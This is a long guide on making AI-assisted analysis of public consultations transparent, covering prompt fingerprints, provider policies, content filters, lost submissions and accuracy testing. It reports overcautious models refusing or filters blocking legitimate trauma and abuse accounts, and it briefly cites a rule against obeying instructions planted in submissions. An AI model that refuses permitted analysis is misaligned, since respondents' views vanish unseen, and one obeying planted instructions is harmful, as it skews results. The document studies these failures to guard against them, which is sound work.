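1. Before the consultation opens, the organizer puts its prompts, settings and code release in one file, along with a long random string.
2. It runs the file through a standard function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any length into a fingerprint of 64 characters.
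3. It publishes the fingerprint and sends a copy to an outside body, which can confirm the date.
4. It publishes the file with the report, and anyone can run the same function and compare the fingerprints.

Changing even a comma produces a different fingerprint, and there is no known practical way to write another file with the same one. The random string stops people from guessing a standard prompt and checking their guess against the fingerprint. If officials need to change the prompt later, they can publish a new fingerprint with the date and the reason.

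A matching fingerprint shows that the file hasn't changed, but not that the organizer used it. An organizer could also prepare five files, publish five fingerprints and later reveal only the file it liked best. An auditor with access to the logs could detect both problems by comparing the prompts in the file with those the software sent.

A vendor whose system prompt took months to develop can reasonably object to publishing it on grounds of trade secrecy. That objection is much weaker for the questions, theme definitions and instructions that the organizer wrote, which the organizer can publish whatever the vendor wants. The vendor could show the full text of the rest to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement. The auditor would check that the public description is accurate and look for instructions that favor one side. This is worse than publication because the public would have to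 trust the auditor, but it is better than relying on the vendor's word.

Publishing prompts raises privacy problems mainly because they can contain people's submissions, either as the text to sort or as examples of how to sort it. The organizer can publish a template with a placeholder for each submission and replace real examples with invented ones. The published prompt then differs from the one the model received, and the choice of examples can influence how the model sorts the other submissions, so the organizer should mark every replacement and let the auditor see the original.

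## Reporting the provider's content policies and model specification

An organizer that publishes every prompt discloses its own instructions but not the provider's. The provider has trained the model to handle political subjects and offensive language in particular ways, and it may add instructions to each request without showing them to the organizer.

Suppose a council consults on a plan to house asylum seekers in a closed hotel, and 900 of the 1,000 responses oppose it, some in abusive terms. A summary by a model trained to give balanced answers might understate how many people opposed the plan, and one by a model trained to avoid hateful language might understate how angry they were, though neither the council nor the provider would have intended this.

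### Where the provider's influence comes from

| Layer | What it does | Who controls it | What an organizer can usually see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | Limits what customers may do with the model | Provider | The public text |
| Model specification | Describes how the model should behave | Provider | The public text, if there is one |
| Training | Determines how the model does behave | Provider | Summaries and some test results |
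| Hidden system prompt | Adds standing instructions to each request | Provider, host or platform vendor | Nothing, unless one of them reveals it |
| Content filter | Blocks or flags text | Provider or host | Some settings |

A usage policy can apply to organizers who have never dealt with the provider. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers anyone who uses its Claude models, including through a cloud service, a reseller or another company's software. If Anthropic suspects a violation, it may limit or suspend access, which could interrupt an analysis. Anthropic may also agree restrictions with some government customers that differ from the public policy. A department with such a contract should disclose any differences that affect the consultation.

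Hidden system prompts are harder to find out about. According to OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company may insert messages that developers building on its models don't know about. Those developers can also give the model instructions that outrank the user's. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and it does so for a user who may not know about the instruction. A platform vendor could override a model's neutrality in the same way without telling the organizer.

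In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI promises never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. It encourages companies that build on its models to follow the same principle but doesn't require them to. An organizer who uses a vendor's platform should therefore ask the vendor for a similar promise.

Filters mostly affect which submissions reach the analysis, so a count of lost submissions is a better guide to their effect than a policy document.

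### OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules on political subjects

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that the new version keeps objectivity as one of its firmer defaults. People can explicitly ask for a particular viewpoint, but the model shouldn't guess which one they want to hear and adopt it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the new and old versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

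The October 2025 version explains in detail what OpenAI means by objectivity. Several of its rules could affect a consultation:

- On moral and ethical questions, the model should generally give context without taking a stance.
- Where views differ, it should present the strongest arguments for each position and give each one attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it.
- On sensitive topics, it should avoid subjective terms unless it is quoting or citing a source.
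- It must not produce hateful content about protected groups, but it may refer to such content in an analysis.
- It may summarize, classify or translate sensitive text that a user supplies, even if it couldn't otherwise produce that text.
- It should ignore instructions inside quoted material, such as a submission that asks the model to assign it to every theme.

An organizer can override the default of objectivity with an explicit instruction, but no customer can lift the ban on hateful content.

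OpenAI bars the model from helping to manipulate the political views of particular people or groups. Its usage policies also prohibit campaigning and lobbying, including mass-producing political messages. The council could therefore ask the model what young opponents of the hotel plan had written, but could not ask it to write posts that play on their fears to win them over.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) is Anthropic's model specification. It describes the values and behavior the company wants from Claude, and Anthropic uses it in training. In a 2026 update on its election safeguards, Anthropic said it trains Claude to treat political viewpoints with "equal depth, engagement, and analytical rigor", a principle it takes from the constitution. The company's usage policy prohibits deceptive political campaigns, misleading information about voting, and content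 that falsely appears to come from a candidate or official.

Some of the policy's less obvious rules matter more to consultations. For example, customers may not use Claude in systems that infer a person's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. A tool that labeled each named respondent "angry" might break this rule, but a chart of respondents' overall feelings probably wouldn't, because the policy permits aggregated or anonymized analysis.

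Customers also may not use Claude to find "specific content to censor on behalf of a government organization", but they may use it for content moderation. If the council used Claude to identify abusive responses and left them out of the published file, it might consider this moderation, while respondents might consider it censorship. The council should ask Anthropic beforehand whether the policy allows this, and publish the answer.

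The policy also requires chatbots that talk to the public to disclose that they are AI, but not which company made the model. An AI interviewer could follow this rule without telling participants who the provider is, which some of them want to know.

### How a rule could change a summary

A model asked to summarize the hotel responses might write one paragraph of objections and one of support, with the best arguments for each side. Every sentence could be accurate, yet a councillor who read only the summary might think opinion was evenly divided.

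The two companies' rules could distort the proportions of a summary in different ways. Anthropic's principle of equal depth might give both sides similar space. OpenAI's rule would give each view space according to how widely it is accepted and the evidence for it. Neither company wrote its rule for consultations, where readers usually need to know how many respondents held each view.

Weighing views by evidence could also hide unfounded fears. Suppose 300 people write that the hotel will increase crime, and the model rates the evidence as weak. It might mention the point in half a sentence or add an unrequested correction. Officials may well want to know that the fear has little basis, but they also need to know that 300 people share it.

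The rules on language would probably have the most effect during theme generation. One respondent might write, "You're dumping this on us because you despise this town." The model could turn this into a theme called "Concerns about fairness". During theme mapping, it might assign the same theme to someone who only wanted a later deadline. The report would count both people as concerned about fairness, and readers couldn't tell how many respondents felt despised.

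Softening can also protect people who wrote something ugly, by making their responses look more respectable than they are. If the model files threats against the hotel's future residents under "community cohesion", officials planning security could miss a warning.

OpenAI's rules don't require any of this. They allow a model to quote strong language and to analyze hateful text that a user supplies. But the model may respond as it would in ordinary conversation when that doesn't suit the task.

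An organizer can try to prevent this with explicit instructions. The council could tell the model to report views in proportion to the number of people who held them, keep the strength of feeling in theme titles, quote strong wording and add no counterarguments. Publishing these instructions with the other prompts would also show readers that the council had considered the problem. The instructions may not work fully, so officials would still need to compare the theme titles with the original responses.

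### What providers have tested

Providers have tested their models for political slant, but mostly in conversation. In November 2025, Anthropic published a test that used thousands of prompts on hundreds of political stances and compared a model's responses in pairs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored as more even-handed than OpenAI's GPT-5 and Meta's Llama 4, and about level with Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. These models are now old, and Anthropic designed the test and used its own model as the grader.

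To check the grading, Anthropic had GPT-5 regrade 250 of the prompts. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the two graders differed most on Llama 4. Staff who investigated found that GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of responses as even-handed when one sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. An AI system checking consultation summaries could make the same mistake and approve a bland summary because it sounded fair.

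OpenAI published its own test in October 2025. According to Briefly's *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, the test used about 500 questions, with five political framings of each topic, some of them emotionally provocative. The article lists the behaviors that OpenAI wanted to reduce, including amplifying a user's emotional political language, and criticizes the company for never defining "bias".

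It makes sense for a chatbot not to join in a user's anger. But a model that learned this habit too broadly might also tone down anger that officials had asked it to report, and OpenAI's questions weren't designed to detect that.

Both companies tested what a model writes when someone asks it about politics. Neither test checked whether a model keeps the proportions when it summarizes, for example, 900 objections and 100 messages of support. So there is some evidence on slant in conversation, but false balance and softened themes in consultation summaries are plausible effects that these tests didn't measure.

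The closest evidence on angry language is Timoneda and Vallejo Vera's test on legislators' tweets, where the models reversed the human coders' finding about which party was less civil. This suggests that models can misjudge one group's tone relative to another's, but not that a provider's policy caused the error.

### Why a specification doesn't describe actual behavior

OpenAI usually writes its model specification to match the behavior it expects zero to three months ahead, and gives four reasons why its models don't fully follow it. Training may not have caught up with the latest text, can accidentally teach behavior that conflicts with the specification, and can't cover every situation. A model can also learn to give the right answers for the wrong reasons, then behave differently in a new setting. OpenAI acknowledged when it published the October 2026 version that its current models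 didn't yet fully reflect it, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

OpenAI has tried to measure how closely its models follow the specification. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a set of 596 short conversations that test 225 points in the specification. GPT-5 Thinking graded each response five times on a scale of 1 to 7, and a median of 6 or 7 counted as compliant. By this measure, GPT-4o complied 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%.

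A model that scores 87% fails about 78 of the 596 conversations. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because they didn't weight the conversations by importance or by how often people have similar ones. The scores are even less informative about consultations, since the test used simple everyday requests rather than long batches of submissions.

*SpecEval* (2025) applies a similar method to several providers. In its main analysis, a provider's model grades its own answers against that provider's specification. This is a useful test of consistency, but a model that inadvertently softens people's language might also fail to detect the softening when it grades the result.

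How a provider trains a model on its specification also matters. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic reported that training older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced the models' own misbehavior to about zero on a test of fictional dilemmas. Training on documents about the constitution, and on stories of AIs behaving well, also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

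In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. A model could therefore be fair when a voter asks about immigration but less fair when it sorts 1,000 responses on the subject. Nobody can tell from the constitution whether this happens, so the council would have to test the model on the sorting task.

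The specification is still worth recording. If the summary of the hotel responses presents both sides at equal length, an outsider who knows that the specification includes a rule on balance can investigate that rule as a possible cause. The specification also helps the organizer decide which errors to look for.

### What an organizer can find out

Organizers can usually get the published policies, but they need to save copies because a link to the policy page could send readers to rules that didn't exist when the analysis ran. In September 2025, Anthropic replaced a broad restriction on political content with more specific rules (Anthropic, 2025). ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such documents, dates the current policy to 12 November 2026 and has captured five versions. OpenAI keeps dated versions of its Model Spec but doesn't announce every update.

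The date of the specification should also match the model. If the council used a model released in August 2026, the October specification might describe behavior that OpenAI had not yet trained into it. The record should give the versions in force when the provider released the model and when the organizer used it.

Information about training is harder to get. The *2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Wan and colleagues, scores AI companies out of 100 on how much they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, although part of the fall may be due to changes in the companies and questions covered. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. A company's score is a rough guide to how much its customers can expect to learn, but it doesn't show whether a particular model treats submissions fairly.

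Government buyers can ask for more information than the public sees. In the US, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) sets out what federal agencies should request when they buy language models. Vought, who directs the White House's budget office, issued the memo, known as M-26-04, to carry out a presidential order against "woke" AI. The memo requires models to be truthful and ideologically neutral.

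For every purchase, agencies must request four things:

- the acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card, which is a summary of how the developer trained and tested the model
- guides for users
- a way for users to report outputs that break the principles

Providers often publish most of this already. The items more useful for a consultation are optional. An agency may request the system-level prompts, including those for handling contradictory or ambiguous information. It may also ask which types of output the filters restrict, how the vendor tested for bias and what the tests found. If the vendor didn't develop the model, the agency can ask what prompts, fine-tuning or filters the vendor added. The memo doesn't mention model specifications.

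Vought acknowledges that agencies buying through a reseller or software platform may get less information, because what they learn depends on the developer's willingness to cooperate. Agencies should avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The memo tells agencies to write contracts that let them terminate if a vendor refuses to correct a violation of the principles.

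The memo's neutrality rule wouldn't cover the problems in the hotel example. It forbids developers to "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's outputs unless users prompt those judgments or can readily see them. A model that softened the responses because it generally tends to be polite would probably comply.

A contractor's own use of AI may also fall outside the rules. Vought exempts AI that a contractor uses incidentally for administrative purposes, for example when the contract doesn't require it. A research firm that chose to analyze public comments with a chatbot might claim this exemption, though the analysis is hardly administrative if the agency hired the firm to do it. Agencies can avoid this dispute by asking about AI in the contract.

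The memo matters to public input because US agencies already use language models to summarize reports, according to Lawfare. The Department of Energy (2026) issued an acquisition letter on the memo in May. But the memo doesn't require agencies to publish the information vendors give them. The memo will also lapse in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it. Organizers elsewhere could put the optional items into their own contracts and add a right to publish the answers.

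GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* raises the question of whether companies and agencies that deploy models should publish specifications too. An organizer could easily do so, because its instructions to the model on balance, tone and offensive language already form a short specification for the task. It could publish them with the results of its checks.

### A model entry

The entry below continues the invented example of Larkfield AI's model, applied to the hotel consultation.

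| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Usage policy | Larkfield Acceptable Use Policy, in force from 3 August 2026; copy attached |
| Contract terms | Civic Forms Ltd's standard terms; no special terms for government |
| Model specification | Larkfield Behavior Guide of 20 July 2026, current when Larkfield released the model on 14 August. A new version appeared on 9 October, between theme generation and theme mapping. Copies of both attached |
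| Relevant clauses | Section 4: present contested political issues even-handedly. Section 7: no demeaning language about protected groups, except when analyzing text that a user supplies |
| Our instructions on these points | Report views in proportion to the number of respondents; keep strong feeling in theme titles; add no counterarguments. Full prompts attached |
| Hidden instructions | Civic Forms' system prompt attached. We don't know whether Larkfield or Northgate Cloud adds others |
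| Known unknowns | Whether training on even-handedness affects summaries of one-sided responses; whether the model softens theme titles |
| Question to Civic Forms, 21 September | Has anyone tested this model on summaries of one-sided opinion? Reply, 25 September: "Not to our knowledge." |
| Question to Larkfield, 21 September | Do you add instructions to requests sent through Northgate Cloud? No reply by 30 November |
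| Question to Larkfield, 15 October | Did the new Behavior Guide change lark-4-medium-2026-08-14? Reply, 22 October: "No. It applies to later models." |

The last question is needed because a new specification doesn't change a fixed model version, but a provider could change its hidden instructions on the same day. Larkfield's reply covers the model but not those instructions, so a careful reader would treat the instructions as unknown for the whole analysis. The council should publish the replies word for word, since a paraphrase such as "the provider confirmed that nothing changed" would hide that omission.

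## Accounting for filtered, refused and removed submissions

An organizer can fully document its model, its prompts and its provider's policies and still publish figures that leave some people out, either because a person removed their submissions or because the software couldn't process them. The percentages in the report still add up to 100, so readers can't tell from them that submissions are missing.

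The remedy is an input account, a table that tracks every submission from receipt to final analysis and shows how many were lost at each step and why. To fill it in, the organizer has to know where submissions are lost and what record each loss leaves.

| Cause | What the software shows | How to find the loss |
|---|---|---|
| A moderator deletes a submission | Nothing, unless the system keeps deleted items | Compare the file with the original upload |
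| Staff merge identical campaign letters | One letter instead of thousands | Store the number of senders with the letter |
| Staff screen out bots or AI-written text | A flag, or just a shorter file | Keep each flagged submission and the rule that caught it |
| The host's content filter blocks the input | An error code | Log every error |
| The model refuses | A normal reply that contains an apology | Reject any reply that isn't in the expected format |
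| The software cuts a long text before sending it | Nothing | Compare the text sent with the original |
| The output stops early or skips a submission | Sometimes a marker, sometimes nothing | Match the list of results to the list of submissions |

### What a content filter blocks

Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud service, publishes the categories and error codes for its content filter. Separate classification models check both input and output for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and rate the text safe, low, medium or high in each category. By default, the filter blocks any input or output rated medium or high, according to Open Exam Prep's *2.4 Content Filtering in Azure OpenAI Service*, a third-party study guide.

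A tenant's submission saying that her husband hit her should pass the filter, because Microsoft rates personal experiences of violence as low severity. But it rates references to stalking or domestic servitude, and detailed descriptions of rape, as high. A neutral reference to a known mass shooting is medium. Personal experiences of self-harm appear under both low and medium, so the filter might pass one account of suicidal thoughts and block a similar one. Microsoft trained and tested these classifiers in eight languages, including English and French, and warns that quality may vary in others. An organizer should therefore test the filter on Welsh or Polish submissions before relying on it for them.

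Users of Microsoft's help forum have complained about false alarms from the Azure OpenAI content filter. *Azure OpenAI content_filter 400 errors blocking safe vaccine misinformation correction* (Rota, 2026) describes an information service that could answer "Are vaccines safe?" but not "I heard they cause autism. Is this true?" *False Positives in Azure OpenAI Content Filtering* (Pierre-Yves, 2025) reports that the filter labeled a French sentence about polite forms of address as sexual. Another user in the same thread, who was trying to summarize reports on wartime Sri Lanka, said the filter flagged half the content for violence. These individual complaints illustrate the kinds of error that occur, but not how often they occur.

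When the filter blocks an input, the software gets an error (HTTP 400) and the model never receives the text. Microsoft's error message lists the rating in each category, so the organizer can log the reason. A blocked output is easier to miss because the request counts as successful. The reply is marked "content_filter" and usually contains no text, so software that checks only for errors could save an empty result. If the filter breaks down, Microsoft processes the request unfiltered, so a submission that was blocked earlier might pass when resubmitted.

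The error applies to the whole request. If the software sends 50 submissions at a time, one blocked text also blocks the other 49. Two such texts among 10,000 submissions could remove 100 submissions from the analysis, 98 of them harmless.

Organizers can relax the filter to block only text rated high in severity, but this could still block a stalking victim's account. Only customers with Microsoft's approval can turn the filter off or have it label text without blocking it. Labeling is probably the best setting for a consultation, because it doesn't block any submissions and staff can use the labels to find distressing ones. Organizers who want to use labeling should apply for approval before the consultation opens and record the settings for inputs and outputs separately.

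### When the model refuses

A refusal is harder to detect than a blocked input because the host reports it as an ordinary reply. In *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?*, Zhu, Stringfield and colleagues (2026) measured how often models refused to process interviews with 21 Black men who had survived firearm violence. They asked two small Llama models to list the themes in each passage and repeated the exercise 118 times with different settings. On average, the models refused 44% of requests, and the refusals left out up to 65% of some men's accounts.

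The models' refusals most often cited overly graphic descriptions of violence, even though the researchers had explained their purpose. A racial slur almost guaranteed a refusal, although the men weren't using it as an insult. The models also often refused passages about sex and race, two of the study's main subjects.

These models are far smaller than those most organizers would use now, so the 44% is a poor guide to current refusal rates. It probably matters more that the refusal rate had almost no relationship to how many of the human coders' themes the models found, and that the best runs matched all 11. An organizer who tested only whether a model found the expected themes could see a perfect score and not notice that accounts were missing.

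Some refusals may also look like answers. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) suggests that the people who rated answers during training may have preferred refusals that offered an alternative. A model mapping themes might decline to discuss a rape and then offer "community safety" as a theme, which the software would accept.

Organizers can catch most refusals by requiring each of the model's replies to contain the submission's number and a theme from the list, and by giving the model a separate code for "could not process". Without that code, refusals could end up under "Other". In the UK's disability benefits report, that row is large enough for hundreds of refusals to go unnoticed.

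Long texts need a similar check. Microsoft's service adds the marker "length" when an output stops early, but not when the organizer's own software has cut a submission, say from 40 pages to ten, before sending it. Because their interviews averaged about 11,500 words, Zhu and colleagues split them into sections of roughly a paragraph for most runs. Splitting keeps all the words, but the model may miss a point that depends on an earlier passage.

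### Submissions that people remove

Human moderators can remove far more than a filter does. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a group that works on public input into technology, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. According to Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, participants contributed 1,127 statements, and moderation removed about three in four, leaving 275.

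The Collective Intelligence Project moderated the statements alone, using criteria set in advance. It removed statements that were hateful, nonsensical, duplicate, irrelevant, badly phrased or technically infeasible, and those about what the product could do rather than what values it should have. According to Huang, Siddarth, Lovitt and colleagues (2024), in a paper also called *Collective Constitutional AI*, the team rewrote statements where possible instead of deleting them. It removed the statement "The AI should report illegal activity" because new principles alone couldn't enable a model to do that. The reason is sound, but the statement still expressed a view about surveillance that some readers would have wanted to see.

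The two organizations disclosed more than most organizers do, including data from before and after processing. But their descriptions of the moderation don't give the number of statements removed under each rule. If nearly all of the 852 missing statements were duplicates, little was lost, but if they were removed as "irrelevant", that would be a serious concern. The paper's results section also states that participants "submitted 275 statements", so a reader who skipped the methods would think that no statements had been removed.

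Anthropic was unsure whether it should have removed further duplicates after moderation, since keeping them might have better preserved majority opinion. In that exercise, votes still showed how many people supported an idea. A consultation has no votes, so merging identical letters without recording the number of senders removes the only measure of support. The Consultation Institute, which publishes guidance for organizers, recommends counting every sender but reporting the shared argument once, with the number of senders beside it and the template letter in an annex.

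The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) largely did this in 2026, when it consulted on children's use of social media and other online services. DSIT's *Growing up in the online world* (2026) counted 116,211 responses, including 33,141 campaign emails, which it kept separate from individually written responses. Its *Summary of evidence document* (2026) reprinted the campaign's text. Officials read another 279 emails one by one, partly because many contained a lot of evidence and didn't follow the questionnaire. They used Consult for the questionnaire's free-text answers.

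DSIT's campaign category covered "near-identical" as well as identical text. Organizers who group letters this way should check for additions, because a respondent may have added a paragraph about her own child to the template. Software can compare each letter with the template and send any added text for analysis.

DSIT also screened its main questionnaire for bots by looking for many responses from one internet address, repeated text and very fast completion. Each of these can have an innocent explanation. For example, residents of a care home may share a connection, and a person who answers only one question finishes quickly. The department promised to exclude or caveat responses that were probably not genuine. The methodology in its June summary mentions "data cleaning" but does not give the number of responses excluded.

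Readers can partly check the effect of the screening. When asked whether the benefits of being online outweigh the risks, 20,538 people answered and 3,996 skipped the question. These add up to the 24,534 questionnaires received, so either the screening had removed nobody or DSIT compiled the table without applying it. Readers cannot do the same check for the first two free-text questions, because the summary gives no totals and describes the results only in bands such as "some" (26–45%).

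AAPOR's Code requires pollsters to describe any screening for bots or fabricated profiles. Text written by AI is a separate problem because a real person may have submitted it. Someone with dyslexia, for example, might ask a chatbot to write up her own opinion. An organizer could flag and count AI-written submissions but should have better evidence than their writing style before excluding them.

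### How a small loss changes the result

Suppose a housing ministry consults on tenancy law and has 10,000 individual submissions to analyze, 1,000 of which describe violence or abuse. Its software sends each one to the model separately. The filter blocks 20% of the submissions about violence or abuse and 0.5% of the other 9,000:

(0.20 × 1,000) + (0.005 × 9,000) = 200 + 45 = 245

The overall loss is only 2.45%, but the share of submissions about violence or abuse has fallen from 10% to 8.2% (800 of the 9,755 analysed). If the filter had blocked 2.45% of every group, the share would have stayed at 10%. A report that used DSIT's bands would describe both 8.2% and 10% as "few", so readers would not see the drop.

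If the ministry published only the total of 245 lost submissions, readers could work out that the true share describing violence or abuse was between 8% (if none of the lost submissions did) and 10.45% (if all did). They couldn't tell that the filter was 40 times as likely to block one group as the other. The ministry therefore needs to report losses by topic.

The fall in the percentage may also understate the harm, because the filter is likely to block the most graphic accounts. Those 200 might include the only tenant who suggested letting victims change the locks immediately.

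Staff can't know the topics of blocked texts until somebody reads them, but they can compare loss rates between groups as soon as the first errors appear. The form may record each person's language, region and answers to multiple-choice questions, none of which need to pass through the filter. Staff can make this comparison only if the organizer asked for such details. DSIT asked very few demographic questions because its questionnaire was already long.

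### Building the account

Pollsters already keep accounts of this kind. AAPOR's *Standard Definitions* (2023) sorts every case in a sample into one of four types: interviews, non-respondents, cases of unknown eligibility and ineligible cases. The response rate is the number of complete interviews divided by the number of eligible cases. AAPOR gives six versions, from lowest to highest, which differ in how they treat partial interviews and cases of unknown eligibility.

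A consultation has no response rate, but the organizer can sort submissions in a similar way, as analyzed, eligible but not analyzed, uncertain, or ineligible. Each submission gets one final status, and the counts for all the statuses must add up to the number received. Here is an account for the housing consultation, with some other losses added.

| Step | Submissions | Describing violence or abuse | Outcome |
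|---|---|---|---|
| Received | 12,600 | Not known | |
| Blank or test entries | 60 | 0 | Ineligible |
| Extra copies from the same sender | 90 | Not coded | Ineligible; one copy kept |
| Unaltered campaign letters | 2,400 | 0 | Reported separately; template in annex |
| Suspected bots | 50 | 4 | Uncertain; left out, with reasons |
| **Sent to the model** | **10,000** | **1,000** | |
| Blocked by the filter | 245 | 200 | Staff read and coded all |
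| Refused by the model | 40 | 24 | Staff read and coded all |
| Cut short | 15 | 6 | Split and run again |
| No usable output | 100 | 10 | Run again; staff coded the three that failed twice |
| **Analyzed at the first attempt** | **9,600** | **760** | |

Without the repairs in the last column, the ministry would have analyzed 12,000 submissions, including the campaign letters. That is 96.4% of the eligible total if the suspected bots were real people and 96.8% if they weren't. Despite these high overall rates, the analysis would have lost 24% of the submissions about violence or abuse. After the repairs, the ministry has analyzed all 10,000.

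If pollsters can't provide these figures, AAPOR's Code requires them to explain why and list the gap as a limitation of the study. An organizer whose vendor can't export a list of errors should do the same.

### Recovering the missing submissions

The organizer can recover most of the losses in five steps:

1. Log every failure, with the submission's number, the time, the task, the model version, the error or marker, and any category and severity the filter gives.
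2. Run failed submissions again one at a time, and split those that were too long.
3. Have people read every submission that the filter blocked, the model refused or the software still can't process.
4. Code those submissions with the same theme list, adding themes if necessary, and mark them as human-coded.
5. Publish the number lost at each step, the reasons, the topics affected and the number recovered.

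Rewording a blocked submission until it passes would alter the evidence in a consultation. In reply to Rota's complaint, a volunteer moderator suggested rewriting users' questions in neutral clinical language before sending them to the model, which might suit a service that answers questions about vaccines.

Staff should read the blocked texts before officials approve the theme list. The model did not process these texts, so it couldn't have generated themes that appear only in them. Texts coded by people should be marked as human-coded, because people and models may code differently. If people coded most of the accounts of abuse, for example, that difference could distort comparisons between abuse and other topics.

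People can code the refused submissions in a manageable amount of time. When officials checked Consult's results on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures, they took a median of 23 seconds to review the themes for each response, according to the Incubator for AI. At that speed, 245 submissions would take about an hour and a half. Coding distressing accounts from scratch is slower, but even at five minutes each, 245 would take about 20 hours. Zhu and colleagues' human coders were able to code everything the models had refused, though the researchers acknowledge that such reading is an emotional burden. Readers need support, and instructions for what to do if a submission suggests that someone is in immediate danger.

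Some organizers have people read everything. The OECD's *AI Consultation Summary* (2026) describes an Australian government consultation on AI in high-risk settings, in which staff read and checked every response and used AI to help summarize them. A filter therefore could not prevent staff from seeing a response. This approach takes more time, and few departments could do it for a consultation the size of DSIT's.

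### Privacy and abusive text

A detailed account can identify the people it is meant to protect. If it lists three blocked submissions about sexual violence from one small town, neighbors might guess who wrote them. AAPOR's Code asks researchers who release information about participants to consider what readily available AI tools could reveal. The organizer can reduce this risk by combining towns into regions or related topics into one row. Blanking out a single small number isn't enough when the table also gives the total, because readers can find the number by subtraction.

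Sensitive text also needs protection when it is sent to a model. *I Don't Think It's a Scam* (2026), a study of online posts about elder abuse, masked names, phone numbers and links before sending posts to outside companies' models. Masking reduces the risk of identification but doesn't remove it, because a story can identify someone without naming them. People who opt out of AI analysis avoid this risk, and the account should give them their own row so that readers don't mistake their submissions for lost ones.

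Publishing every submission in full would let outsiders check the account, but it could spread threats and slurs under a government's name. The organizer can avoid this by deciding separately whether to analyze a submission and whether to publish it. In the consultation on housing asylum seekers in a hotel, the council could count an abusive objection, code the point it makes about the hotel, and leave the text out of the public file. The council would report how many submissions it withheld from publication and the rule it applied to each. An auditor could read the originals in confidence to check that the council hadn't classed ordinary criticism as abuse.

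## Testing and reporting how far the model shaped the result

An input account can show that every submission reached the analysis, but not that the model sorted each one correctly. To show that, the organizer needs to test the model's sorting and publish the results in enough detail for readers to judge how demanding the tests were.

| Test | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Comparison with human coders | Themes and labels on which the model and people differ |
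| Repeat runs with the same settings | How much of the result is chance |
| The same analysis with a second provider's model | Findings that depend on the choice of model |
| Reworded prompts | Findings that depend on the organizer's wording |
| A search for rare points | Views missing from the theme list |

Running the software again costs little, so most of the expense is human coders' time. The organizer should choose the second model and the reworded prompts before seeing any results.

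### Recall, precision and F1

Recall is the share of the human coders' themes that the model also found. Precision is the share of the model's themes that the coders also marked. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which lies closer to the lower one:

F1 = 2 ÷ (1/recall + 1/precision)

In an example from the annex to the Incubator for AI's evaluation for the Department for Work and Pensions, a reviewer marks a response with themes A and C, and the model marks it only with A. The model found one of the two themes, so recall is 0.5. Its one theme was right, so precision is 1. F1 is 2 ÷ (2 + 1), or 0.67. Evaluators usually calculate this for each response and average the results.

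F1 is more informative than the percentage of decisions on which a model and a human coder agree. If a response raises two of the 20 themes on a list, a model that marks no themes still agrees with the coder on 18 of 20 decisions, or 90%, but its F1 is zero. Cohen's kappa, another common measure, corrects for the agreement that two coders would reach by chance.

All of these scores depend on the human labels. F1 counts every disagreement with the reviewer as an error, but two careful people often disagree about what a response means, so a perfect score of 1 is rarely realistic.

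### The transport department's two sets of figures

The Department for Transport's tool found 75% of the human themes in blind tests but 90% in non-blind ones, where officials started from its output and corrected it. Its other scores were also higher in the non-blind tests.

| | Blind | Non-blind |
|---|---|---|
| Recall of themes | 75% | 90% |
| Precision of themes | 50% | 91% |
| F1 for theme mapping | 0.75 | 0.93 |
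| Data for the theme test | 11 questions, 9,100 responses | 32 questions, 198,000 responses |
| Data for the mapping test | The same 11 questions | 7 questions, 720 responses |

The biggest difference is in the precision of the tool's themes. When coders worked without the tool, half of its themes had no match on their lists. When officials saw the tool's themes first, they kept 91% of them without substantial changes. Some of the unmatched themes may have been real points that the coders had missed or thought too minor to list, and others may have been made up. The department can't tell how many there were of each, because it used another model to match the two lists.

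The gap between the columns doesn't measure how much the tool influenced officials, because the data also differed. Paid online workers answered and helped to code eight of the 11 blind questions, while the live data came mostly from real consultations. The department also upgraded its models during the live pilots. A call for ideas on national transport strategy appears in both columns. Its theme recall averaged 75% on three blind questions and was 84% on 19 live ones, while precision rose from about 60% to 89%. The gap therefore persists when the subject is the same, though the sets of questions and the number of responses still differ.

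An organizer has to disclose which test design it used, because the same tool scored an F1 of 0.75 in a blind test and 0.93 in a non-blind one. The blind score measures how closely the tool reproduces an analysis that people did without it, while the non-blind score measures how little reviewers changed the tool's output. A minister who read only the non-blind score might think that a separate human analysis would have come out almost the same.

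Averages can also hide weak results on individual questions. In the blind tests, mapping F1 ranged from 0.62 to 0.90 and theme recall from 57% to 85%. An organizer should therefore publish the score for each question.

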